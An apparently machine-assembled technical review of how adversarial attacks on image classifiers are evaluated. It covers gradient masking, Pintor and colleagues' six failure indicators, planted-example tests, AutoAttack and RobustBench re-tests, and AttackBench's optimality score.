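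The later failures were cases of gradient masking. In one, the agent wrapped a non-differentiable operation in a stand-in whose gradient was the sum of the input pixels. The software accepted this gradient, but it did not point in a useful direction. When the gradients led away from adversarial examples, the agent never found a correct fix. These results describe models from early 2025, several generations behind current ones, so they are a poor guide to what an agent could do now.

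## Finding out why an attack failed

When an attack finds no adversarial example, data from the run can help to explain why, such as the gradients, the loss at each step and the intermediate images. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor and colleagues use these data to debug attacks. They describe six ways in which a gradient attack can fail and give an automatic test and a remedy for each.

### Six failures and their indicators

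They start from a general algorithm that covers most gradient attacks:

1. Choose a starting point, which may be the original image, a random point near it or an image from another class.
2. If the model has no usable gradient, choose a stand-in model to attack instead.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss and take a step.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a fixed number of iterations.
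6. Return the best image found anywhere along the path.

Pintor and colleagues minimise the loss instead of maximising it, so a falling loss means progress.

| Failure | Step affected | The indicator fires if | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | 3 | the gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA, or a numerically stable loss |
| Unstable loss | 3 | the loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within 0.001 of the image | expectation over transformation |
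| Silent success | 6 | the returned image is classified correctly, but an earlier one on the path was not | return the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | 3 and 5 | the last 10 iterations account for 1% or more of the total fall in the loss | more iterations or longer steps |
| Transfer failure | 2 | the image fools the stand-in model but not the target | attack the complete defence |
| Unconstrained failure | 3 | the attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | change the loss |

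The evaluator first tests the gradient and the stability of the loss on ten random images, because a full attack would be pointless if either were faulty. The evaluator reports a failure if even one image shows a problem. After the attack, the evaluator checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, applies the remedies and repeats the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails and no other indicator has been triggered, the evaluator runs the unconstrained test, again on ten images. Pintor and colleagues accept that the remedies for transfer failure and unconstrained failure are hard to automate, because both require someone to understand the defence.

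The measure of instability is:

V = min(1, average of |L₀ − L_i| / |L₀|)

Here L₀ is the loss at the image and L_i is the loss at the i-th nearby point. If L₀ is 2.0 and the nearby losses differ from it by 0.05 on average, V is 2.5% and the indicator does not trigger. On the nine models that Pintor and colleagues used to set the threshold, V averaged 41% for one defence with noisy losses, 100% for another, and about 3% or less for the rest. Any threshold between 10% and 30% would have given the same result. However, they tested the indicators on those same models, so the separation may not hold for other models.

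Reimplementing this test also requires choosing how to draw the points, because the paper's text and pseudocode differ. The text describes an l2 ball of radius 0.001, but the pseudocode draws each pixel change from an interval of width 0.001. For a CIFAR-10 image, the pseudocode's perturbations are about 16 times as long.

### Has the loss stopped falling?

The convergence test uses the lowest loss found so far, so that a temporary rise does not count. If B_i is this value after i iterations, n is the length of the run and k is the number of final iterations to examine, the test computes:

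D = (Bₙ₋ₖ − Bₙ) / (B₀ − Bₙ)

Pintor and colleagues set k to 10. A made-up run of eight iterations shows the calculation with k = 3.

| Iteration | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.00 | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Lowest so far | 2.00 | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The lowest loss falls by 0.02 over the last three iterations and by 1.22 over the whole run. D is therefore 1.6%, and the indicator fires. If the loss at iteration 7 had been 0.79, D would have been 0.8% and the run would have passed.

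With k = 10, a ten-iteration run that makes any progress always has a D of 100%, because the last ten iterations are the whole run. A low D is harder to interpret, because PGD with steps that are too large also levels off early and would pass the test without finding a good solution.

### The last point instead of the best

Pintor and colleagues found the silent-success fault in the PGD code of four widely used Python libraries: CleverHans 4.0.0, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. All four return the image from the last iteration, even if the attack found an adversarial example earlier and moved away from it. If an image is misclassified at iteration 30 of 50 but classified correctly at iteration 50, the evaluation records a failure and overstates robust accuracy. A wrapper that tracks the run and returns the best image fixes this.

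The fault seems to matter little on smooth models. The indicator never fired on an undefended network or an adversarially trained one. It fired on 23% of images for k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations, and on 33% for a defence that randomly transforms each image.

If a defence is randomised, an image that seems to fool the classifier at some step of the attack may have done so by luck, so an evaluator who keeps the best image from all the steps should test it again with new random draws of the defence.

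There is little evidence on whether the libraries have since corrected the fault. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, July 2025) still described recording the best perturbation as an improvement over "many existing libraries". This suggests that the fault was still common, but the paper did not name the libraries or versions, so we can't tell which of the four still had it. Evaluators can check their own version by saving every image along the path and comparing the best one with the image the library returns.

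Other coding errors are easier to notice. Cinà and colleagues found in *AttackBench* that Foolbox's l0 version of FMN crashed during projection, and that Torchattacks' version of DeepFool crashed on certain class labels. Some attacks ran to the end but failed a basic check. With no limit on the perturbation, Foolbox's version of the Brendel–Bethge attack found adversarial examples for only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the norm.

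### Seven defences re-evaluated

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven defences on 100 test images each, then applied the remedies the indicators suggested. They tested defensive distillation on MNIST and the others on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the lower of the robust accuracies from two APGD runs, one with cross-entropy loss and one with DLR loss.

| Defence | Indicators on the original attack | Original | After fixes | APGD |
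|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | unavailable gradient, unconstrained failure | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all | unstable loss, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 9% | 28% |
| Random image transformations | unstable loss, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 0% | 12% |
| Diverse ensemble | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% | 0% |
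| Local-stability detector | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77% | 1% | 3% |
| JPEG compression | unavailable gradient, transfer failure | 74% | 1% | 51% |
| Deep neural rejection | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 3% | 2% |

Some of the repairs were simple. Computing the loss from the logits fixed the attack on defensive distillation, which trains a network until its probabilities saturate and the cross-entropy gradient disappears. The diverse ensemble's designers had run PGD for only ten iterations, and running it for 100 reduced robust accuracy from 48% to 0%. With steps of 0.003, ten iterations can move a pixel value by at most 0.03, which also explains why the attack failed even when the perturbation size was unlimited.

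Earlier tests of the two defences that reject suspicious images, the local-stability detector and deep neural rejection, used a version of PGD that followed the raw gradient instead of its sign. Its steps were too small to make progress. For deep neural rejection, Pintor and colleagues also changed the loss to stop the attack from ending in the rejection class.

The attack on JPEG compression needed a larger change. The defence's designers had used DeepFool to attack the network without the compression step, then tested the resulting images on the full defence. DeepFool stops just across the decision boundary, so its images transfer poorly. Pintor and colleagues used BPDA to attack the complete defence and optimised the images to be misclassified as confidently as possible. Their version of the defence also contained an extra layer that distorts the gradients, so their result is not a test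 of JPEG compression alone.

Running APGD with both losses did about as well as debugging the attack on four of the seven defences. APGD's step rule handles short runs and tiny gradients, and the DLR loss avoids the saturation caused by distillation. On the other three defences, robust accuracy was 12 to 50 points higher under APGD than after debugging, because APGD does not average over noise or replace a missing derivative.

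Running APGD with only one loss could have made some defences look stronger than they were. On defensive distillation, cross-entropy left 99% of images correctly classified, while DLR left none. Cross-entropy was the stronger loss on the local-stability detector, where it left 3% correctly classified and DLR left 68%. DLR also did worse on deep neural rejection, leaving 20%, because that defence gave unusual images almost equal scores for every class. This made the denominator of the loss extremely small, and the loss saturated.

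Two indicators still fired on k-winners-take-all after the repairs. The warnings were correct, because Pintor and colleagues had averaged the loss over only 2,000 nearby points, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had used ten times as many to break the defence.

Most of these results show only that the indicators detect known mistakes, because Pintor and colleagues chose defences whose evaluations earlier work had already discredited. Deep neural rejection is a better test because no one had broken it before, and several of its designers also co-wrote *Indicators of Attack Failure*. The evidence on false alarms is limited but encouraging. No indicator fired on the undefended network, the adversarially trained one, an Android malware detector or a network that recognises spoken keywords.

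### Benchmark models and silent indicators

Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six recent robust models, five of them from the RobustBench leaderboard. The unconstrained-failure indicator fired on all six, and no other indicator fired. On five of the models, two to five of the ten test images resisted an attack with no limit on perturbation size, depending on the model and loss. On the sixth, by Stutz and colleagues, all ten images resisted it. Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable.

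If an attack fails even with no size limit, that shows the search can get stuck, because the attacker could have replaced the image with one from another class. It does not show that adversarial examples exist within 8/255 of the original, because the search may have got stuck far from the image, in a region that a limited search would never enter. The warning was still justified for at least one of the models, because AutoAttack had reduced the Ding model's robust accuracy well below the level that APGD reached alone.

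Pintor and colleagues concede that even when no indicator fires, a stronger attack may still reduce robust accuracy, because the indicators detect only known failures. They probably miss failures caused by imbalanced gradients, which can let PGD settle smoothly at a point where the classifier is still right, with a stable loss, a non-zero gradient and no sign of further progress.

### The 2019 checklist

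Several of the indicators automate advice from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which contains a checklist of common evaluation mistakes. It divides them into severe flaws, common pitfalls and special cases. Many of the checks compare two results that should have a known order:

- an iterative attack should succeed more often than a single step;
- a larger budget should never lower the success rate;
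- doubling the number of iterations should not raise it noticeably;
- a gradient-free attack should break very few images that a gradient attack misses;
- an attack with no size limit should always succeed.

The last check is the same as the unconstrained-failure indicator, although Pintor and colleagues present that failure as a new discovery. The doubling test measures success directly, whereas their convergence indicator uses only the loss but needs no additional run. The checklist also gives some absolute limits. For example, at an l-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

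Other checks isolate one part of the defence. If a defence relies on randomness, the evaluator can fix the random choice, confirm that the attack works, and then gradually restore the randomness. If the attack fails even with the choice fixed, something other than the randomness is stopping it.

According to the guidelines, passing every check is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation, because a completely ineffective defence could pass them all and some of the strongest defences had not been through every check. Researchers also have to apply the list themselves, and many did not. Pintor and colleagues point out that the thirteen defences Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 appeared after the guidelines.

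### Planting an adversarial example

The checklist also suggests testing a new attack on a model deliberately built to be vulnerable. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned this into a test that stays close to the defence under evaluation. For each test image, it works as follows:

1. Draw 999 random points from inside the budget, and usually one point from a corner of the l-infinity box.
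2. Pass these points and the original image through every layer of the defended network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the corner point and the other for everything else.
4. Move the decision boundary almost up to the corner point, so that the planted adversarial example is hard to find.
5. Run the original attack on the new classifier.

If the new layer cannot separate the two groups perfectly, the test skips the image. Otherwise, the corner point is an adversarial example within the budget, so an attack that finds none has missed one. Zimmermann and colleagues require an attack to succeed on at least 95% of images. They also try several hundred random points on each classifier, because passing the test is weak evidence of a strong attack if random guessing would also pass.

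The difficulty of the test needs tuning. On a defence by Mustafa and colleagues, PGD left 32.32% robust accuracy, APGD 8.16% and FAB 0.71%. Making the test harder by moving the boundary towards the planted point lowered the test scores of PGD and APGD, while FAB still succeeded every time. But if the test is too hard, even a strong attack may fail it. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore start with the hardest version and make it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds, then check that the attack still does much better than random guessing.

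The original attacks failed the test on eleven of thirteen published defences with flawed evaluations. Two of the eleven had not been broken before. For one, by Sarkar and colleagues, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had left some normalisation layers in training mode, so the model's behaviour changed during the attack. Correcting this and increasing PGD from 20 to 75 steps raised the test score to 100% and reduced robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

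The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues, whose original attack ignored the detection step. For detectors, Zimmermann and colleagues add an inverted test, in which the attack must find an image that the detector rejects. This catches attacks that pass the ordinary test only because the detector rarely rejects anything. The original attack scored 26% on the ordinary test and 63% on the inverted one. A new attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

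Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move images away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test cannot detect this flaw because the modified classifier labels every original image correctly. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the test could not be made harder.

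The two-class test probably also fails to detect a poor choice of loss. With only two classes, cross-entropy and the margin loss rank images in the same order, so an attack using cross-entropy could pass the test and still do badly on the original ten-class model. DLR cannot be used on the modified classifier without changing its formula.

Unlike the indicators, the planted-example test works for attacks that use no gradients, but a low score does not show what went wrong. A successful attack is still valid if it scores low. Four of the improved attacks that had broken these defences scored below 95%, which suggests that stronger attacks on the defences may exist.

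## Attack ensembles and the re-testing of published defences

Repairing a failed attack takes time and some understanding of the defence. An evaluator can also run several different attacks on each image and count the image as robust only if they all fail.

### The worst case for each image

Two attacks with almost the same success rate can fail on different images. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack each succeeded on between 56% and 57% of the test images, and at least one of them succeeded on 58.12%.

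An attack's loss, step rule and starting point determine its path through the images near the original, and the attack succeeds only if that path reaches a misclassified one. The choice of path matters little for images very close to the decision boundary, where almost any attack succeeds, and not at all for images with no adversarial example within the budget. For the images in between, success depends on the path, so two attacks can each miss a few different images and still have the same average success rate.

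Adding an attack to an ensemble never reduces the number of images broken, but the gain depends on how much the attacks' failures overlap. Two attacks that each miss 10% of the vulnerable images will together miss only 1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same images.

Different attacks often fail on the same images. If PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack had failed independently, roughly one test image in a thousand would have been vulnerable but missed by both. The actual figure was nearly seven in a thousand, judging by SDM, which broke 58.79% of the images on its own. Combining similar attacks helps even less. APGD broke 57.28% of the images, and adding those PGD broke would have raised this by less than 0.03 percentage points.

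### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four attacks that search in different ways. The standard version leaves the user nothing to tune:

- APGD with cross-entropy makes one untargeted run of 100 iterations.
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss makes nine runs of 100 iterations, each aimed at a different wrong class.
- FAB, the minimum-norm attack that follows the decision boundary, also makes nine targeted runs of 100 iterations.
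- Square Attack, the random search that needs no gradients, makes one run of 5,000 queries, all of them forward passes.

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. They include every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet. An evaluator can save time by skipping images for which an earlier attack in the ensemble has already found an adversarial example.

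Croce and Hein chose targeted runs after comparing them with untargeted ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models. Targeting made APGD with DLR stronger in 35 of 36 cases and FAB in 29 of 32. The targeted versions had the advantage of nine runs against five, but the extra runs can hardly explain the largest gaps. On a network trained with sensible adversarial learning, targeting lowered robust accuracy under APGD from 48.41% to 35.93%. Targeting also reduces FAB's computation enough to make it practical on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

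The table shows the robust accuracy of six models that Croce and Hein tested, under each attack in the ensemble and under all four together. The last model is for MNIST and the others are for CIFAR-10.

| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon (adversarial training, extra data) | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
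| Wang and Zhang (bilateral training) | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Pang (no adversarial training) | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Chan | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Xiao (k-winners-take-all) | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Jang (MNIST) | 94.05% | 93.56% | 94.74% | 88.00% | 87.99% |

Three of the four members fail badly on at least one of these models. Cross-entropy breaks few images on the Pang network, Square Attack does poorly on the Chan network, and FAB breaks nothing at all on k-winners-take-all, where 79.28% is also the accuracy on unaltered images. Targeted DLR is the most dependable. Across all 49 deterministic models in the study, it was never more than 12 points behind the best member. The corresponding figure is 59 points for FAB and about 89 for both cross-entropy APGD and Square Attack. (Croce and Hein's text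 gives 70 for Square Attack, but their appendix includes a network on which it was 88.5 points behind.)

Combining the attacks' successes image by image lowers robust accuracy much less than including the right attack in the ensemble. On the 49 models, all four attacks together lowered robust accuracy by at most 2.2 points more than the best single attack. On the six models trained for l2 robustness, they lowered it no further than targeted DLR alone. AutoAttack is useful mainly because an evaluator does not need to know in advance which attack will work. For example, Square Attack is usually the weakest of the four on CIFAR-10, but it was the strongest on k-winners-take-all and on the MNIST models.

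Randomised defences need a different version of AutoAttack. Both APGD attacks make one untargeted run and average 20 gradients at each step. Square Attack runs for 1,000 iterations and accepts a change only if it improves the average loss over 20 forward passes. Croce and Hein leave out FAB because the adversarial images it produces lie too close to the decision boundary.

### What the 2020 re-test found

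Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. They obtained the original networks where they could and retrained the others from published code. Of the 49 deterministic models, 48 had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than their designers had reported. For the other model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 percentage points higher than the reported one, which came from a PGD attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation.

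Robust accuracy fell by more than 10 points on 13 of the 49 models, and by more than 30 on eight of those. On the other 36, the median fall was 2.9 points. Some of the original papers had tested only a subset of the images, which could partly explain the smaller differences. Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomised defences. Robust accuracy fell in all nine, by 5.9 to 37.7 points, and by more than 10 in seven.

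Standard adversarial training held up well. The robust accuracy of the network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. Carmon's network, which was trained with extra data, fell from 62.5% to 59.53% and had the highest robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255.

By contrast, the accuracy under attack of an MNIST defence by Taghanaki and colleagues fell from 64.25% to 0.00%. The defence maps the network's internal features in a way meant to reduce the effect of perturbations. APGD with cross-entropy left 30.50% of images correctly classified, while targeted DLR and Square Attack each left none.

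Adversarial training does not separate the two groups cleanly. Of the 13 models with large falls, six ended at about 1% or less. Five others used the variants of adversarial training that produce imbalanced gradients and kept 27% to 37%, so they had some real robustness, but less than models trained with the standard method and far less than their designers had claimed. The remaining two were k-winners-take-all and a second Pang network, which was adversarially trained and fell from 55.0% to 43.48%.

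AutoAttack can also overestimate robust accuracy. It left k-winners-take-all with 18.50% robust accuracy, but when Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, this fell to 8.0% on 500 images. The adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues brought it close to zero. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it finds the true worst case.

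The RobustBench leaderboard made this one-off re-test ongoing. It has separate tracks for different datasets and budgets, and ranks the models on each track by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It also records their accuracy on unaltered images, their architecture and any extra training data. Readers can therefore compare two defences without relying on the attacks their designers chose.

### Why stronger attacks matter

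The argument for stronger attacks has four premises:

1. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound, so it equals the true value plus an error that is never negative.
2. The size of this error differs between models.
3. A model with higher measured robustness can therefore have lower true robustness.
4. Researchers judge progress by comparing measured values.

Weak attacks can lead to wrong rankings of defences and false claims of progress. Stronger attacks reduce this risk by shrinking the errors in the robustness estimates.

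The argument depends mostly on the second premise. If every measurement were five points too high, the ranking would still be correct, but the 2020 results show that the errors were very unequal. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, the adversarial-interpolation network had the highest published figure, 68.7%, but ranked 17th under AutoAttack. The Wang and Zhang network in the table above fell from second place to 22nd. The standard adversarially trained network rose from 17th to tenth because seven models with higher published figures turned out to be less robust.

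Researchers probably make this worse when they try many variants of a defence and keep the one that scores best under a weak attack, because they tend to end up with a variant on which that attack fails.

A stronger attack gives a tighter bound on each model's robust accuracy, but it improves a comparison only if the evaluator uses it on both models. Suppose two defences each have a true robust accuracy of 40% and a measured one of 50%. If a strong attack lowered only one measurement to 40%, the defences would falsely appear to differ by ten points. This is a reason to use a standard ensemble, and it makes results from adaptive attacks harder to compare, because those attacks differ from one defence to the next.

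### Two objections

One objection is that further improvements to attacks hardly matter, because new attacks now change the results for adversarially trained models by a point or less. Results from Xie and colleagues largely support this. They pooled their probability margin attack (PMA) with 16 others and ran the pool on the ten leading CIFAR-10 models of the time. On nine of them, robust accuracy was only 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than under AutoAttack. Most attacks late in the sequence broke few or no further images, and FAB, which came last, broke none.

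The tenth model, which mixes the outputs of a robust classifier with those of an ordinary one, fell by 0.99 points. The table compares it with the four models ranked closest to it.

| Model | PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack | Pool of 17 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 73.98% | 71.10% | 71.00% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 73.60% | 70.70% | 70.56% |
| Mixed classifier | 74.96% | 68.06% | 67.07% |
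| WideResNet-28-10, first version | 70.65% | 67.75% | 67.57% |
| WideResNet-28-10, second version | 70.31% | 67.31% | 67.20% |

The mixed classifier ranks first under PGD with cross-entropy, third under AutoAttack and fifth under the pool. A change of one point is enough to move it two places because the leading models' scores are so close. Under AutoAttack, seven of the nine adjacent pairs in the top ten differ by less than 0.75 points. The order of models that close is also uncertain because each score, measured on 10,000 test images, has a standard error of about half a point.

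A better reply to the objection is that nobody can tell in advance which models have small errors. The leading models look safe to test with a weaker attack only because strong attacks have already been run on them. New defences have not yet been tested this way, and in 2020 some of the defences with the best published results had among the largest errors.

The other objection, which Gilmer and colleagues raised in 2018, is that real attackers rarely need to keep to small norm-bounded changes. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, rotate it, cover part of it or choose another picture. A classifier could be robust to all changes within 8/255 and still give no protection against these tactics.

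This objection is a good reason not to read a leaderboard score as a measure of security. It doesn't count against using strong attacks, because a test of norm-bounded robustness should still be accurate. An attacker who can make larger changes can usually make small ones too, so a defence that fails within 8/255 also fails against that attacker. It is also easy to check whether a perturbation is within 8/255, and much harder to define which crops, rotations and added objects leave an image's meaning unchanged. But if the objection is right, making an attack a tenth of a point stronger has no known value for security and matters only for comparing research results.

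### The leaderboards in 2026

In 2026, *VanillaBench* collected the results of all 186 models on RobustBench's four main tracks. The table compares the highest robust accuracy on each track with the best result from the 2020 re-test. Both columns show accuracy under AutoAttack, but the 2020 figure for ImageNet covers only 1,000 images.

| Track | Models | Best in 2020 re-test | Best in 2026 | That model's accuracy on unaltered images |
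|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 59.53% | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 72.91% | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 28.42% | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 27.6% | 62.12% | 78.80% |

Later attacks have lowered the leading models' scores by far less than the gains of 14 to 35 points, so most of this progress must be real. Some of it comes from differences in the newer networks' architecture, size and training data rather than from better defence methods.

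Later attacks have found a few adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed on these tracks. Xie and colleagues combined PMA with targeted APGD and tested the combination on 29 leading models. It took about a quarter of AutoAttack's running time and gave lower robust accuracy on every model, by 0.02 to 0.15 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.02 to 0.09 on CIFAR-100 and 0.03 to 0.09 on ImageNet.

These tests do not cover the current CIFAR-10 leader, which scores higher than the best model Xie and colleagues attacked (71.10%). The top entry on all four tracks is a version of MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues that makes the internal features of an already trained network sparser. K-winners-take-all also makes features sparser, and it masks gradients. This is a good reason to test the current leaders with more than AutoAttack, though it does not show that MeanSparse masks gradients too.

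The leaderboard also has no models newer than 2024, so readers have to judge later defences by whatever tests their designers ran.

### Cutting the test to save computation

AutoAttack takes a lot of compute on large networks, and some researchers run only part of it. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) tests a new final layer for existing robust models. The layer chooses the class whose typical feature vector is closest to the image's features. It computes those typical vectors partly from the old classifier's predictions for the current batch of images. A tiny change to an image can alter one of these predictions and make the output jump, so Wang expects ordinary gradient attacks to do badly.

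To deal with this, Wang runs APGD on two stand-ins, the old classifier and a smooth version of the new one, and tests the resulting images on the real model. Wang then runs Square Attack directly on the real model, but leaves out FAB, cuts the APGD steps from 100 to 40, and uses only a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Wang estimates that the resulting scores are about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench.

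The reported improvements range from 0.4 to 5.6 points, so an error of half a point is larger than the smallest of them, which amounts to ten of the 2,500 images. Wang argues that the comparison is still fair because the old and new models face the same attack settings. The comparison is fair only if the shorter attack misses about as many adversarial examples on both models, and the new layer's jumps make that doubtful.

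Wang omits FAB because it was ineffective against the models in the study. But in 2020 it was the strongest attack in the ensemble on five of the 49 models, including the bilateral and sensible training networks. It might not help here, since it also failed completely on k-winners-take-all, whose output jumps in a similar way. The way Wang combines the attacks may also weaken the evaluation. The paper defines the final score as the lowest accuracy under any attack in the suite, which, taken literally, means that Wang does not pool the successes image by image.

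The highest CIFAR-10 score in the paper is 76.4%, which would put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of MeanSparse at 75.28%. Subtracting half a point for the shorter attack leaves a lead of about 0.6 points, or 15 images. The standard error of a score on 2,500 images is about 0.85 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

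## Measuring how strong an attack is

Whether an attack counts as strong depends on the model and on what the evaluator measures. FAB, for example, is the strongest attack in AutoAttack on some models and ineffective on others.

### Four kinds of strength

A strong attack can mean one that breaks a large share of images within one perturbation budget, finds small perturbations on average, comes close to the best known results, or breaks many images for the computation it uses.

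These measures can rank two attacks differently, even on five images. In this made-up example, the classifier labels all five correctly before the attacks. Minimum-norm attack A uses 1,000 queries per image, and attack B uses 200.

| Image | Distance found by A | Distance found by B | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
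| 5 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

| Measure | A | B | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at a budget of 0.5 | 60% | 40% | A |
| Mean distance | 0.90 | 0.56 | B |
| Images on which it matches the best known distance | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | A |
| Images broken within 0.5 per 1,000 queries | 0.6 | 2.0 | B |

Success at one budget depends on which budget the evaluator picks. At 0.8, B breaks all five images and A only four.

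The mean depends heavily on the worst result, and it is undefined if the attack fails on any image. If A had found no adversarial example for image 5 and the evaluator averaged only the successes, A's mean would fall to 0.375, and A would look stronger than B because of its failure. The median is less sensitive to such cases, and A is stronger by this measure here, with a median of 0.4 to B's 0.6.

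### Why authors' own comparisons mislead

A paper that introduces an attack nearly always reports that the attack beats earlier ones. Cinà and colleagues argue that these comparisons are unreliable because the papers use different models, test images, settings and numbers of queries.

Unequal settings can decide which attack looks stronger. The main tests of SDM, for example, split APGD's steps into short runs but let SDM run without interruption. Tuning matters as much, since it improved FMN by more than many new attacks improve on their predecessors. An author who tunes a new attack but runs older ones with default settings could report a similar gain without having a better algorithm.

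The choice of models can also exaggerate an attack's advantage. For example, ACG's lead over APGD was far larger on one CIFAR-10 model than on most others. Two papers that report results for "APGD" may also have used different code with different defaults.

### How AttackBench works

AttackBench runs attacks on the same images and models, with the same query limit. Cinà and colleagues first classify every attack by its type and norm, loss, starting point, update direction, optimiser and step-size schedule. Many attacks are very similar. For example, PGD and the older basic iterative method (BIM) differ in this classification only in the norms they support.

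Each attack may use 2,000 queries per image, enough for 1,000 steps with one forward and one backward pass each. A wrapper around the model counts the passes, so the limit can be enforced without changing the attack's code. After 2,000 queries, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient, so the code keeps running but makes no progress. The wrapper also stores the best perturbation found so far, because some attacks return the last image instead of the best.

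A fixed-budget attack does not return a distance, so AttackBench runs it at ten values of the perturbation budget ε. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one value that works and one that does not, then narrows the gap by binary search. The ten runs share 2,000 queries, so each gets about 100 steps. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which normally takes far more steps, is also held to the 2,000-query limit. AttackBench therefore measures how well attacks perform within this limit, and some would do better with more queries.

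The models are five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. The CIFAR-10 group includes an undefended network and k-winners-take-all, the defence that masks its gradients. All attacks run with their default settings.

### The optimality score

The score compares an attack's robustness-perturbation curve with the attack frontier, which takes the smallest perturbation that any attack in the pool found for each image. Let c be the model's accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's curve from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the area under the frontier. A stronger attack has a smaller area. The score is:

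(c ε₀ − A) / (c ε₀ − A*)

An attack that never succeeds has an area of c ε₀ and scores 0, while one that matches the frontier everywhere scores 1. If c is 0.9, ε₀ is 1, the attack's area is 0.50 and the frontier's is 0.45, the score is (0.9 − 0.50)/(0.9 − 0.45), or about 0.89. Cinà and colleagues call the score on one model local optimality and its average over several models global optimality.

In the five-image example, A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.71. A's poor result on image 5 does not lower its score, because the integral stops at 0.8 and any larger distance counts as 0.8. This keeps one failure from dominating the score the way it dominated the mean.

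However, the hardest image in the frontier determines ε₀. If one unusually robust image raised ε₀ from 1 to 2 in the worked example and both areas stayed about the same, the score would rise from 0.89 to 1.30/1.35, or 0.96. A score in the high 0.90s can therefore hide a noticeable gap at the budgets people care about.

The score also changes with the pool of attacks. If somebody added a better attack that lowered the frontier's area from 0.45 to 0.40, the old attack's score would drop from 0.89 to 0.80 even though its own results hadn't changed.

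### Which attacks led

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and the original authors' code. They ran all 102 on CIFAR-10 and 35 on ImageNet. They report 815 experiments in total, but the runs they itemise add up to 650. The percentages are global optimality scores.

| Norm | First on CIFAR-10 | Next on CIFAR-10 | First on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
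| l0 | sigma-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | sigma-zero |
| l1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 90.9% | APGD |
| l2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% each | targeted APGD, 92.2% | DDN |
| l-infinity | targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | targeted APGD |

No attack is clearly the best except under the l0 norm. APGD does well under the other three norms, even though it was designed for a fixed budget. Under l1 on ImageNet, it scored 98.0% and PDPGD scored 97.3%. APGD took about three times as long, so an evaluator with little computing time might prefer PDPGD.

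The averages depend on which models are in the benchmark. Under l2, the best implementation of FAB scored between 86% and 97% on four of the five CIFAR-10 networks and 1.2% on the fifth, k-winners-take-all. Its average over all five is 75.4%, but without k-winners-take-all it would be 94.0%, second only to DDN.

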